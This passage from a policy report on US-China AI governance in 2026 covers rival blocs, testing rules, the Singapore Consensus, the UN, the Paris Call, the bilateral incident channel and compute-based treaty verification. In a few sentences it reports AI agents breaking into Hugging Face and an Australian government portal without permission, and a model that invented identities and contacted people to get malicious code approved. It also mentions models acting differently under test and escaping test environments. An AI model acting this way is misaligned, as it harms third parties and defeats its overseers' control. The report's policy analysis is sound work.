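But a ban on joining WAICO is a poor way to protect secrets. Nothing China has announced about WAICO would require a member to hand over information about American chips, and a country that stays out can still leak it. The United States could instead ask Pax Silica members not to re-export chips or pass on confidential plans, whatever other groups they belong to. It could then let them join any safety work that WAICO may do.

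Kazakhstan also has more to lose from choosing than most members. It borders both China and Russia, and for decades its governments have followed a "multi-vector" foreign policy of keeping good relations with several powers at once. If Washington insists on a choice, Kazakhstan will have to weigh access to American investment against good relations with China, which buys much of what it exports.

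Many other developing countries may judge both Pax Silica and WAICO mainly by the practical help they provide. In consultations before a United Nations meeting in July, governments were the only group to rank help with building skills and institutions first, while most other groups put safety first. The Carnegie Endowment reports that some commentators in India saw Pax Silica as a "club" whose members could control choke points in the chip supply chain. India joined anyway, perhaps because it would rather be among the countries controlling them.

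*US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) describes mass protests in the Philippines against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. The protesters were objecting to a large project in their own country, so the protests are weak evidence of whether Filipinos would prefer WAICO. They do suggest that a government may lose support at home by joining an American supply chain.

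### Which moves were reactions

China proposed WAICO more than four months before the United States launched Pax Silica, so WAICO cannot have been a response to Pax Silica. The White House published its plan for winning the AI race only three days before Li's speech, which left China too little time to design an organisation and a 13-point plan in response. Earlier American actions may have contributed. The United States had restricted chip sales to China since 2022 and had helped launch the network of safety institutes without China. Li's warning about a monopoly fits this explanation, but China might still have proposed its own organisation if the United States had acted differently.

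The events of 2026 are harder to interpret. No country had announced that it would join WAICO before July, and then 29 signed three weeks after the Pax Silica summit. China may have hurried to answer the summit, but Xi had promoted the proposal in November 2025, and Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) shows that preparations were under way a week before the summit began. The annual Shanghai conference in July was also a natural occasion for the signing. China's ratification came a few days before the San Francisco Declaration, so it was not a response to it.

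China's clearest response to Pax Silica has been criticism. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) accuses the ten signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. The American draft letter, a reaction to China's World AI Cooperation Organization, is more consequential because it would change what other countries are allowed to do. The United States hardened its position after China set up the organization, whereas critics of blocs usually predict that a bloc will lead its rival to harden its position.

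### Do rival groups produce rival rules?

If blocs lead to rival rules, a company would probably find it hard to follow both the American and Chinese ones. Testing before release is a useful example because both governments have a policy on it and it matters for catastrophic risk.

China made such testing compulsory in August 2023 for companies that offer the public generative AI able to influence opinion. They must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. To meet a national standard, they must test the model on at least 1,000 sampled questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. The standard lists political risks first, such as calls to overthrow the state, followed by discrimination, commercial violations and other harms.

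The American policy is voluntary. Tanner and colleagues explain that in June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which developers of the most powerful models can give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order rules out any compulsory licence and sets no test that a model must pass.

The two policies differ on this point, but a company could follow both by giving the American government early access to a model and then putting it through the Chinese assessment.

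US and Chinese requirements for AI models do conflict over politics. Since July 2025, the US government has been supposed to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 should fail that requirement, while one that describes them in detail would risk failing the Chinese assessment. A company that wanted to sell to both the US government and the Chinese public would therefore need two versions. But the two countries could keep their rules on political speech and still use the same test for whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

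Bloc membership also does not predict whether a government requires testing. The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration, yet its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for severe risks and report serious incidents. The EU is therefore closer to China than to the United States on compulsory testing. It postponed some of its other rules, on high-risk uses of AI, by 16 months, but the European Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, before Pax Silica existed.

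Rules on labelling AI-generated content follow the same pattern. Since September 2025, China has required visible labels on much of this content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. The EU's transparency rules, which took effect in August 2026, require machine-readable marks and disclosure of deepfakes. A video can carry both sets of labels. The United States has no general federal labelling law.

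The rules do differ, but mostly because of domestic politics, and the differences are older than both groups. It would be stronger evidence that blocs produce rival rules if WAICO members adopted China's tests because they had joined, or if Pax Silica members dropped safety laws to please the United States. There was little sign of either by late 2026. Participants in the July discussion thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents, which are still new enough for each group to shape. For example, if agents from the two sides identified themselves in incompatible ways, investigators would find it harder to trace an attack that crossed from one side to the other.

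### Two groups among many

Some specialists think both groups matter less than their publicity suggests, because governments already discuss AI in many overlapping forums. Within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, there was a G7 summit with AI executives, a United Nations meeting open to all 193 member states, a large AI conference in Geneva, and WAICO's launch in Shanghai. India and the United Arab Emirates belong to Pax Silica and also meet China, Russia and Brazil in BRICS. Leaders from Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, and Togo, which signed the WAICO agreement, sit on a new commission about spreading the benefits of AI.

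This makes a complete split less likely, because a country shut out of one group can raise a problem in another, and no single government can close every channel. But small countries have few officials who understand AI, and each new forum takes more of their time. Several participants in the July discussion feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would together encourage governments to see every AI question as a contest between two sides.

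That could affect safety work soon. At the Geneva conference in July, CAICT, the Chinese research body that helped to found CnAISDA, invited organisations around the world to pool their methods for testing AI models. Japan, Singapore and several other members of the network of safety institutes also belong to Pax Silica. If the United States treated CAICT's project as one of the "duplicative initiatives" in its draft letter, testers from these countries would have to stay out of it, even for work on methods that are already public. The State Department could avoid this by adding a sentence to the letter that exempts joint work on testing and warnings about accidents.

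## Singapore and other go-betweens

Several governments, scientists and international bodies try to keep American and Chinese work on AI safety connected. Singapore is the clearest example among governments. It belongs to Pax Silica and to the network of safety institutes, but has also twice brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on which safety problems most need study.

### The Singapore Consensus

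The first meeting, on 26 April 2025, drew more than 100 people from 11 countries. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Others came from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, and one came from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the United States had put on its Entity List a month earlier. The list includes nobody from a US federal agency or a major Chinese AI company, and the contributors did not speak for their employers.

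A committee of eight wrote the first draft. Two members were from Tsinghua and the others from the United States, Canada and Singapore. The committee drew on the international AI safety report that Bengio leads and on published research plans, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and the American standards agency NIST. Participants then commented in writing and in person, and the organisers revised the text over several rounds to keep the points most people agreed on. Because the text came from scientists, no government had to sign it.

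The Consensus divides technical safety research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** measures how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes tests for dangerous abilities and for signs that people could lose control of a system, and secure ways for outsiders to examine a model without stealing it.
- **Development** covers how to specify what a system should do, build it that way and check the result.
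- **Control** covers how to monitor a system in use and intervene when it goes wrong. It also includes tracking AI across society and preparing for failures.

Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei as well as the large American developers. Five of the 14 members of the new steering committee came from Chinese organisations, among them Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, the best-known scholars behind China's safety institute, CnAISDA. The new text adds a fourth area, society's ability to withstand AI failures, because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough.

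A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. For example, developers should give an agent only the access it needs, make its actions traceable and make sure people can interrupt it. The report also compares relevant rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. This comparison could be useful soon, since some specialists expect the United States and China to split over standards for agents.

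American and Chinese academics already work together on AI more than researchers from any other two countries, so they did not need Singapore to meet. Singapore also brought in company staff and government testers, and got them to work on one text. The network of safety institutes has never run a joint exercise with CnAISDA, but people from both took part in the Singapore meetings.

The Consensus does not oblige anyone to fund or carry out the research. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Agreeing on what to study does little to make companies use those methods.

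### Which research rivals can share

Safety research can help a rival build stronger AI. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for instance, can make it safer and more capable at the same time. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a 2025 paper by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, judges joint research by four risks:

- It could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere.
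- It could improve a rival's capabilities more than one's own.
- It could reveal other secrets, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure.
- It could give a rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

The paper applies these criteria to four kinds of work. It finds verification and shared protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, though it does not rule out cooperation on the last two.

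| Area | Main dangers | What rivals could share more safely |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security, or a hidden flaw lets one side fake compliance | Ways to confirm facts that a developer has already declared, such as the compute used in a training run |
| Protocols and best practices | Governments push standards that favour their own companies | A common definition of an AI incident, or methods for setting risk limits |
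| Infrastructure | A partner uses shared compute to build harmful systems, or tampers with shared tools | General software for running tests |
| Evaluations | Techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities also improve it, and cyber or weapons tests rely on secret knowledge | Tests for false or biased content, and research on how reliable tests are |

Verification looks safer because it can be limited to confirming what someone has already said. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so each government knew in advance how much the other would see. A check on compute could similarly report only one agreed figure. The two sides could make backdoors harder to hide by developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

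Evaluations are riskier because a technique used to measure a model can also improve it. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers now build this instruction into their products. A test of dangerous abilities can also show weapon makers how much progress they have made.

One case of sharing during the Cold War met these criteria. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and both countries were safer if neither had an accidental launch.

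Bucknall and colleagues rely on judgement rather than measurement, and they assess the dangers of cooperation without weighing its benefits. Siddiqui and another co-author worked at the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, so they had some reason to favour cooperation. But the paper's reasoning is specific enough for a sceptical official to check it one project at a time.

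The Singapore priorities need this kind of check. They include shared filters to keep weapons-related material out of training data, but a detailed list of what to filter could help someone find that material. Rivals could more safely share methods for testing whether a filter works.

### Can a member of Pax Silica be a go-between?

At the end of 2025, Singapore was the only South-East Asian country in Pax Silica (Ang, 2025). Its digital ministry described the Pax Silica declaration as non-binding (MDDI, 2025). The ministry later told parliament that participants at the summit had discussed opportunities in advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure, which it called "key industries for Singapore".

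Joining Pax Silica does not seem to have damaged Singapore's standing with China so far. The second research meeting took place five months after Singapore joined, and more large Chinese companies contributed than in 2025. China also invited Singapore to join WAICO. CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) reported in September that the government was still considering the invitation. In November Prime Minister Lawrence Wong ended a visit to China by saying that Singapore wanted to stay open to both American and Chinese technology (Yew, 2026, *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*). Singapore and China agreed during the visit to deepen their cooperation on AI.

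The United States may be harder to satisfy. Its draft letter to partners calls signing the Pax Silica declaration "a commitment" and not just a membership subscription, according to CNA's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). If officials send the letter unchanged, Singapore may have to turn down WAICO. The American chip rule of November 2026 also covers Singapore, despite its Pax Silica membership, and gives Washington a way to press Singapore over its contacts with China. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, responded to the rule by seeking "trusted access" to AI infrastructure.

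Singapore could reduce this risk by keeping its research meetings separate from WAICO and from any discussion of chips. American companies have attended the meetings twice, so they evidently see some value in them.

### Scientists' meetings and a neutral host

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, are smaller meetings of prominent Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI, including bans on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval and on systems that help design weapons of mass destruction. Because the scientists did not represent their governments, they could propose specific limits two months before American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI. At a later dialogue in Venice, participants identified verification as a subject for joint research.

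Neither government has adopted the red lines. The group is also narrow. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have been leading figures in the dialogues, and all four sat on Singapore's 2026 steering committee, so the agreement in Singapore is only partly independent evidence that Chinese and Western experts share concerns.

Switzerland mainly offers a place to meet. The official American and Chinese talks of May 2024 took place in Geneva, and Switzerland plans to host the next global AI summit there in 2027. Meeting in a neutral country spares each government from travelling to its rival's capital. It also makes inviting China less politically contentious than it was for Britain, whose governing party argued over the invitation before the Bletchley summit. But the two powers must already be willing to talk, and in 2024 they could have met somewhere else. At the 2027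 summit Switzerland will also face the problem France and India had, which is how to keep the gravest risks in a declaration that dozens of governments will sign.

### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who review the evidence each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every member state and first met in Geneva in July 2026. Neither covers military AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list of panel members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel still includes both American and Chinese experts.

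UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that the dialogue gives every country a voice and the panel gives them all the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Talks between two rivals alone could not do either. The panel's evidence may be more useful to small governments, which cannot test frontier models themselves, than to the United States or China.

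Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that in November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres urged governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He also wanted them to report serious incidents and near misses to each other. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on minimum standards for frontier AI and on common ways to evaluate and verify its risks. In September he had warned that isolated pauses in AI development would not work if nobody could verify them, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

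Guterres has some support. In September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call governments together when AI became dangerously capable. Singapore, Kenya and Kazakhstan signed, but the United States and China did not.

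A year could be enough for part of this. The nuclear accident convention took only five months, and an AI version could require early warnings without giving inspectors access to laboratories. Agreeing on inspections would probably take much longer, as the failed talks on biological weapons suggest. Guterres will not be there to push for either, because he leaves office at the end of 2026 (The Munich Eye, *Antonio Guterres urges AI risk framework within a year at Barbados summit*).

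### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France brought governments and AI companies together to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as first-day signatories. The later list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) includes Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

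The Call is more specific than most summit declarations about what companies will do. Developers promise to disclose their models' known risks and to have ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise would cover unreleased systems like the one behind the attack on Hugging Face. Governments and companies also promise to share warnings about serious incidents and to publish test results in a common format, except for sensitive findings.

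OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft made these promises to foreign governments without waiting for Washington. The Call therefore gives middle powers a direct link to American developers that a deal between the American and Chinese governments might not have. It does little to connect the United States and China, because no Chinese company signed either. For example, the signatories acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards from downloadable models, but the Chinese developers of many such models have made no promises.

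### What go-betweens can and cannot change

Critics object that none of these go-betweens has leverage. Singapore cannot make an American or Chinese company delay a model, and the UN cannot force a permanent member of the Security Council to accept inspectors. Leverage matters less when both sides already want the result, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when the World Health Organization checked their smallpox vaccine.

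Singapore has not yet done any comparable checking between the United States and China. But it helped lead the safety network's joint tests, and researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory have contributed to both of Singapore's meetings, so it would be well placed to organise a repeat of one of the tests at that laboratory. Singapore would need no leverage over either government to do this, and the repeat would give them more than another list of priorities.

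Critics also say that everyone can sign these texts because they are vague. The Singapore Consensus covers nearly all technical safety research but leaves out policy, so its contributors did not have to agree on whether to slow development. The Paris Call asks developers to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate", and Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the Call too weak. Defenders can reply that the Singapore texts are clearer about loss of control than the New Delhi declaration, which both powers signed. Shared definitions are also useful because governments cannot exchange warnings about AI incidents until they agree on what an incident is. But the Paris Call sets no common limit on risk, so a developer could keep every promise it made under the Call and still release a model that another signatory considers too dangerous.

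The third objection is that hosts have commercial interests. Singapore wants AI investment, and staff from the agency that regulates and promotes its technology industry helped coordinate the writing of both Singapore texts. France is home to Mistral, one of the companies that signed the Paris Call. This gives both countries a reason to avoid rules that would slow sales. However, Singapore's interest in both the American and Chinese markets also gives it a reason to keep both sides involved, since it would lose business if either stopped trusting it. Its commercial interest makes it a more credible host for research on test methods than for negotiations over which models companies may sell.

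## The US-China AI talks of 2026 and what a treaty would have to verify

Singapore can bring American and Chinese experts together, but only the two governments can promise to warn each other about accidents or accept limits on their own AI programmes. They first held formal talks on AI in 2024 and agreed on a dialogue in September 2026. Washington kept tightening its chip controls in the meantime, so the talks help test whether blocs stop rivals from working together.

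### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round.

That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up little by agreeing, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. They did not agree on any way to verify the promise, which would have meant opening their nuclear command systems, among the most secret things either country has, to inspection.

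The talks resumed under President Trump. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok 2026) is more cautious, describing an idea that the leaders discussed but did not formalise. Former American officials told Chow that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That gives the United States a reason to talk even to a government it distrusts, though Chinese officials have reason to say little if the talks would reveal such information.

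### The dialogue and the incident channel

On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Both men mainly handle economic policy, and The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that they discussed AI alongside trade. Bessent proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok write that less than two weeks before the meeting, three US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. China called the accusation groundless, but the meeting went ahead.

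Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on the website ChinaTechNews, quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
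| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Trump uses the term for AI in general, while researchers reserve it for AI far beyond human ability. An official who used the researchers' definition could argue that the channel does not cover accidents with ordinary models. The Chinese text avoids this problem because it does not use the term.

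The governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman welcomed the dialogue but said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

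Stan points out that the White House did not define an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government promised to report anything in particular, so the channel is closer to the 1963 hotline than to the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents.

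### Shenzhen

Bessent set out his hopes for the next summit in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Six days later the Commerce Department announced its new limits on chips and on remote access to them. The limits took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

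Bessent described the most specific result on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying the leaders had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", which is a much narrower promise. Many warships have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. A rule about "any" military decision would forbid this, but a rule about "major" actions might not.

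It is also unclear what a human would have to do to count as involved in the decision. Both an officer who chooses each target and one who has ten seconds to approve a machine-generated list are involved.

China's published account does not confirm the agreement. In the Xinhua report reproduced in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks for coordination to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" but does not mention military decisions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish guardrails but does not list any. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the promise on military AI would work.

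Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since he had accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons in 2024. If he did, the new promise covers many more weapons than the 2024 one. But only the US has described the agreement, so China could easily deny it later.

At the Shenzhen gathering, Trump also opposed global rules that could "control or stifle" AI, in the words of EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's mentions a separate meeting of officials under the new dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

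### Talking while tightening the chip limits

These events are good evidence against the strong claim that a bloc prevents its rival from talking. China kept talking even though the United States led Pax Silica, accused Chinese companies of theft and tightened its chip limits within days of a summit. China does sometimes break off talks in protest, as it did in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control discussions because of American arms sales to Taiwan. It did not do so over the new chip limits.

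A weaker form of the claim could still be true, because talks can continue while achieving less than they otherwise would. By early December neither side had publicly reported sending a warning through the incident channel or running a joint test. George Chen, a consultant interviewed by Lim and Kok, said China sees America's "zero sum" attitude as the main problem, and he expected cooperation only on certain shared interests. He thought more sensitive subjects, such as AI weapons and distillation, could wait for later meetings. China might have offered more without the chip limits, but there is no way to test this.

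Defenders of a bloc can argue that strength brought China to the talks, and there is some evidence for this. In *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), CSIS judged that the Chinese government wanted to avoid new tariffs and export controls, which gave it a reason to keep relations with Washington friendly. But China got no relief from the chip limits, and it made no concession on AI that it was known to have refused before. It was also willing to talk before the American build-up of 2026, since it had sent officials to Geneva two years earlier.

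The timing also fits poorly with the argument that a wider American lead produces better talks. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 15% behind American ones on benchmark scores early in the year, 9% behind in May and 3% behind by early October. The talks became more formal as this gap shrank. This shows that progress did not depend on a growing lead, but it does not prove that a smaller lead helped, because benchmark scores are a narrow measure and the United States still had far more computing power.

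A better test would be a specific exchange, such as the United States dropping a planned chip limit in return for outside tests of China's frontier models, but it did not publicly make such an offer with the November limits. The case is also weak evidence on whether unity among allies gives leverage, because the United States negotiated the dialogue alone and not on behalf of its allies.

### Accidents and tariffs

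The AI incidents of 2026 probably gave both governments another reason to talk. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to ChinaTechNews, an OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government portal without permission in June, and it emerged in August that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to get malicious code approved. Several heads of AI companies then called for stricter regulation of frontier AI.

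These events all happened after the agreement in May to resume talks, so they cannot explain it. They could explain why the American proposal in September was about incidents, since a channel for warnings is an obvious response to a summer in which AI agents broke into other people's systems.

Trade may have mattered even more. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the dialogue came in the same package as a two-month extension of a tariff truce, lower tariffs on roughly $30 billion of goods and a Chinese promise to buy American coal. Both leaders wanted the visit to succeed, and an AI dialogue was an easy result to add. If trade was the main reason, the dialogue could suffer if the truce falters, even if neither side has changed its mind about AI. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new chip curbs and the unfinished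 tariff deal as tests of the improved relationship.

The talks would be less exposed to trade disputes if specialists met on fixed dates. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need to talk regularly before a crisis begins.

### What the dialogue could do next

Most proposals for the dialogue start with the incident channel. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the channel needs named contacts, an agreed way to classify incidents, and emergency procedures. He thinks it could work without strategic trust, because both countries have the same vulnerabilities.

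Bessent's proposal in New York set the reporting threshold at incidents that threaten national security. Officials applying that test might not have reported the attack on Hugging Face, since the victim was a private company. A rule based on what the AI did would be easier to apply. For instance, each side could promise to warn the other within 24 hours if an AI system left its test environment and broke into an outside network. A lower threshold would produce many trivial reports and reveal more about unreleased models, while a higher one might delay the warning until after the damage had spread.

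A hotline also works only if officials on the other end are willing to answer. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Routine test messages and minor reports would show early on whether the AI channel works.

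Companies will usually know about an AI accident before their governments do. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private companies were missing from the plan. Each government would have to require its own developers to report accidents quickly. Otherwise, officials could share only what they happened to learn through the channel.

The specialists quoted in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* were speaking at a Brookings Institution event in Washington in October. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested "selective sharing", beginning with incidents that are already public. The attack on Hugging Face would suit this well, since investigators have published detailed accounts of it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed technical exchanges on three problems:

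- measuring the risk that people lose control of a model
- testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test
- building test environments that a capable model cannot escape

Both countries could take part in these exchanges without restraining their own programmes. The third topic would have been directly useful in July.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, the 2025 study, compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found overlapping concerns about whether AI systems are reliable and whether people can understand how they work. Shared wording is weaker evidence of common ground than shared practice, but it gives negotiators a place to start.

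James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked at the Brookings event whether arms control was a suitable model at this stage. "The short answer is no," he said. He thinks the two sides see the risks too differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He would begin with standards and guidelines.

### Enough inspection to catch cheating, but not too much

Limits on frontier AI probably cannot work without inspectors, though warnings and technical exchanges can. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains why inspections are hard to agree on.

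Two states that both arm often end up poorer and no safer relative to each other. Both would gain by agreeing to arm less, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is monitoring. An agreement needs enough openness to show that nobody is cheating, but the same openness can reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. If detecting cheating requires more openness than a state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even when both sides sincerely want one.

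Suppose negotiators could rate inspectors' access from 0 to 10. If inspectors need at least 6 to detect cheating and a state feels safe only up to 4, no level satisfies both conditions. Better tools can help. A satellite that counts missiles from orbit might reduce the access inspectors need on the ground to 3. Or an instrument that reports only one agreed fact might let the state feel safe at 7.

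Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War. These rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq's leaders, for example, feared that inspectors who could go anywhere would help the United States find and attack them. They had some grounds for this fear, since American intelligence did use the inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services.

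AI makes the trade-off worse in some ways. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest when a technology is used throughout the economy and its military and civilian versions look alike. Both are true of AI. An inspector checking one data centre for forbidden training might learn about a bank's customers, a company's methods and an army's plans. The inspector would also learn where the power and cooling equipment is, which would help anyone planning sabotage.

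But to enforce a limit on a model's size, inspectors mainly need to know how much computation went into the model. Negotiators could therefore try to design a check that reveals this amount but hides the weights, the data and the purpose.

### A draft treaty built around chips

In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI published a full draft of a treaty based on this idea. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would halt progress towards superintelligence until they could develop it safely, but could keep using existing AI systems.

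The treaty would ban any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers could carry out runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under monitoring, and smaller ones freely. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 38 times the limit, to train Llama 3.1 405B, the 2024 model that the safety institutes chose for their first joint test.

Verification would start with members registering their AI chips and moving every group more powerful than 16 H100s into declared data centres. They would track new chips from the factory to these sites. Inspectors and technical devices would then check what the chips were doing, for example whether they were running an existing model or training a new one. To find hidden chips, members would rely on satellite images, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites.

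The reason for the 16-chip limit becomes clear from a rough calculation. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision often used for training, and in practice might manage 40% of that. The time needed for a training run is then:

| H100s | 10²² operations | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | About 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 79 years |
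| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 289 days |

A group of 16 unregistered chips would take five years to reach the banned level, so the coalition can safely ignore groups that small. A thousand hidden chips could reach it in a month. They would need less than two megawatts of power, so the site might not stand out in a satellite photograph. Smugglers could supply the chips. The servers that American prosecutors say were diverted to China cost $2.5 billion. At the price CSIS used, that would buy roughly 100,000 H100s, 100 times as many as needed.

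A developer could break the limit without building a dangerous system. A run of 10²⁴ operations would be much smaller than the one behind Llama 3.1. Because the limit is low, inspectors can miss a small violation and still have time to find a large one. A run a thousand times over the limit would be far harder to hide, because it would occupy 100,000 H100s for most of a year.

Better training methods would shrink that margin. If research made training three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and its training would go unmonitored. The draft therefore lets a technical body adjust the thresholds, and also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify.

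The research ban faces Coe and Vaynman's problem. Inspectors can count chips, but a new training method may be a few pages of mathematics. To check that nobody is working on one, inspectors would have to interview researchers and examine their work, and would learn many other secrets in the process. This part of the treaty is much less plausible than the part about chips.

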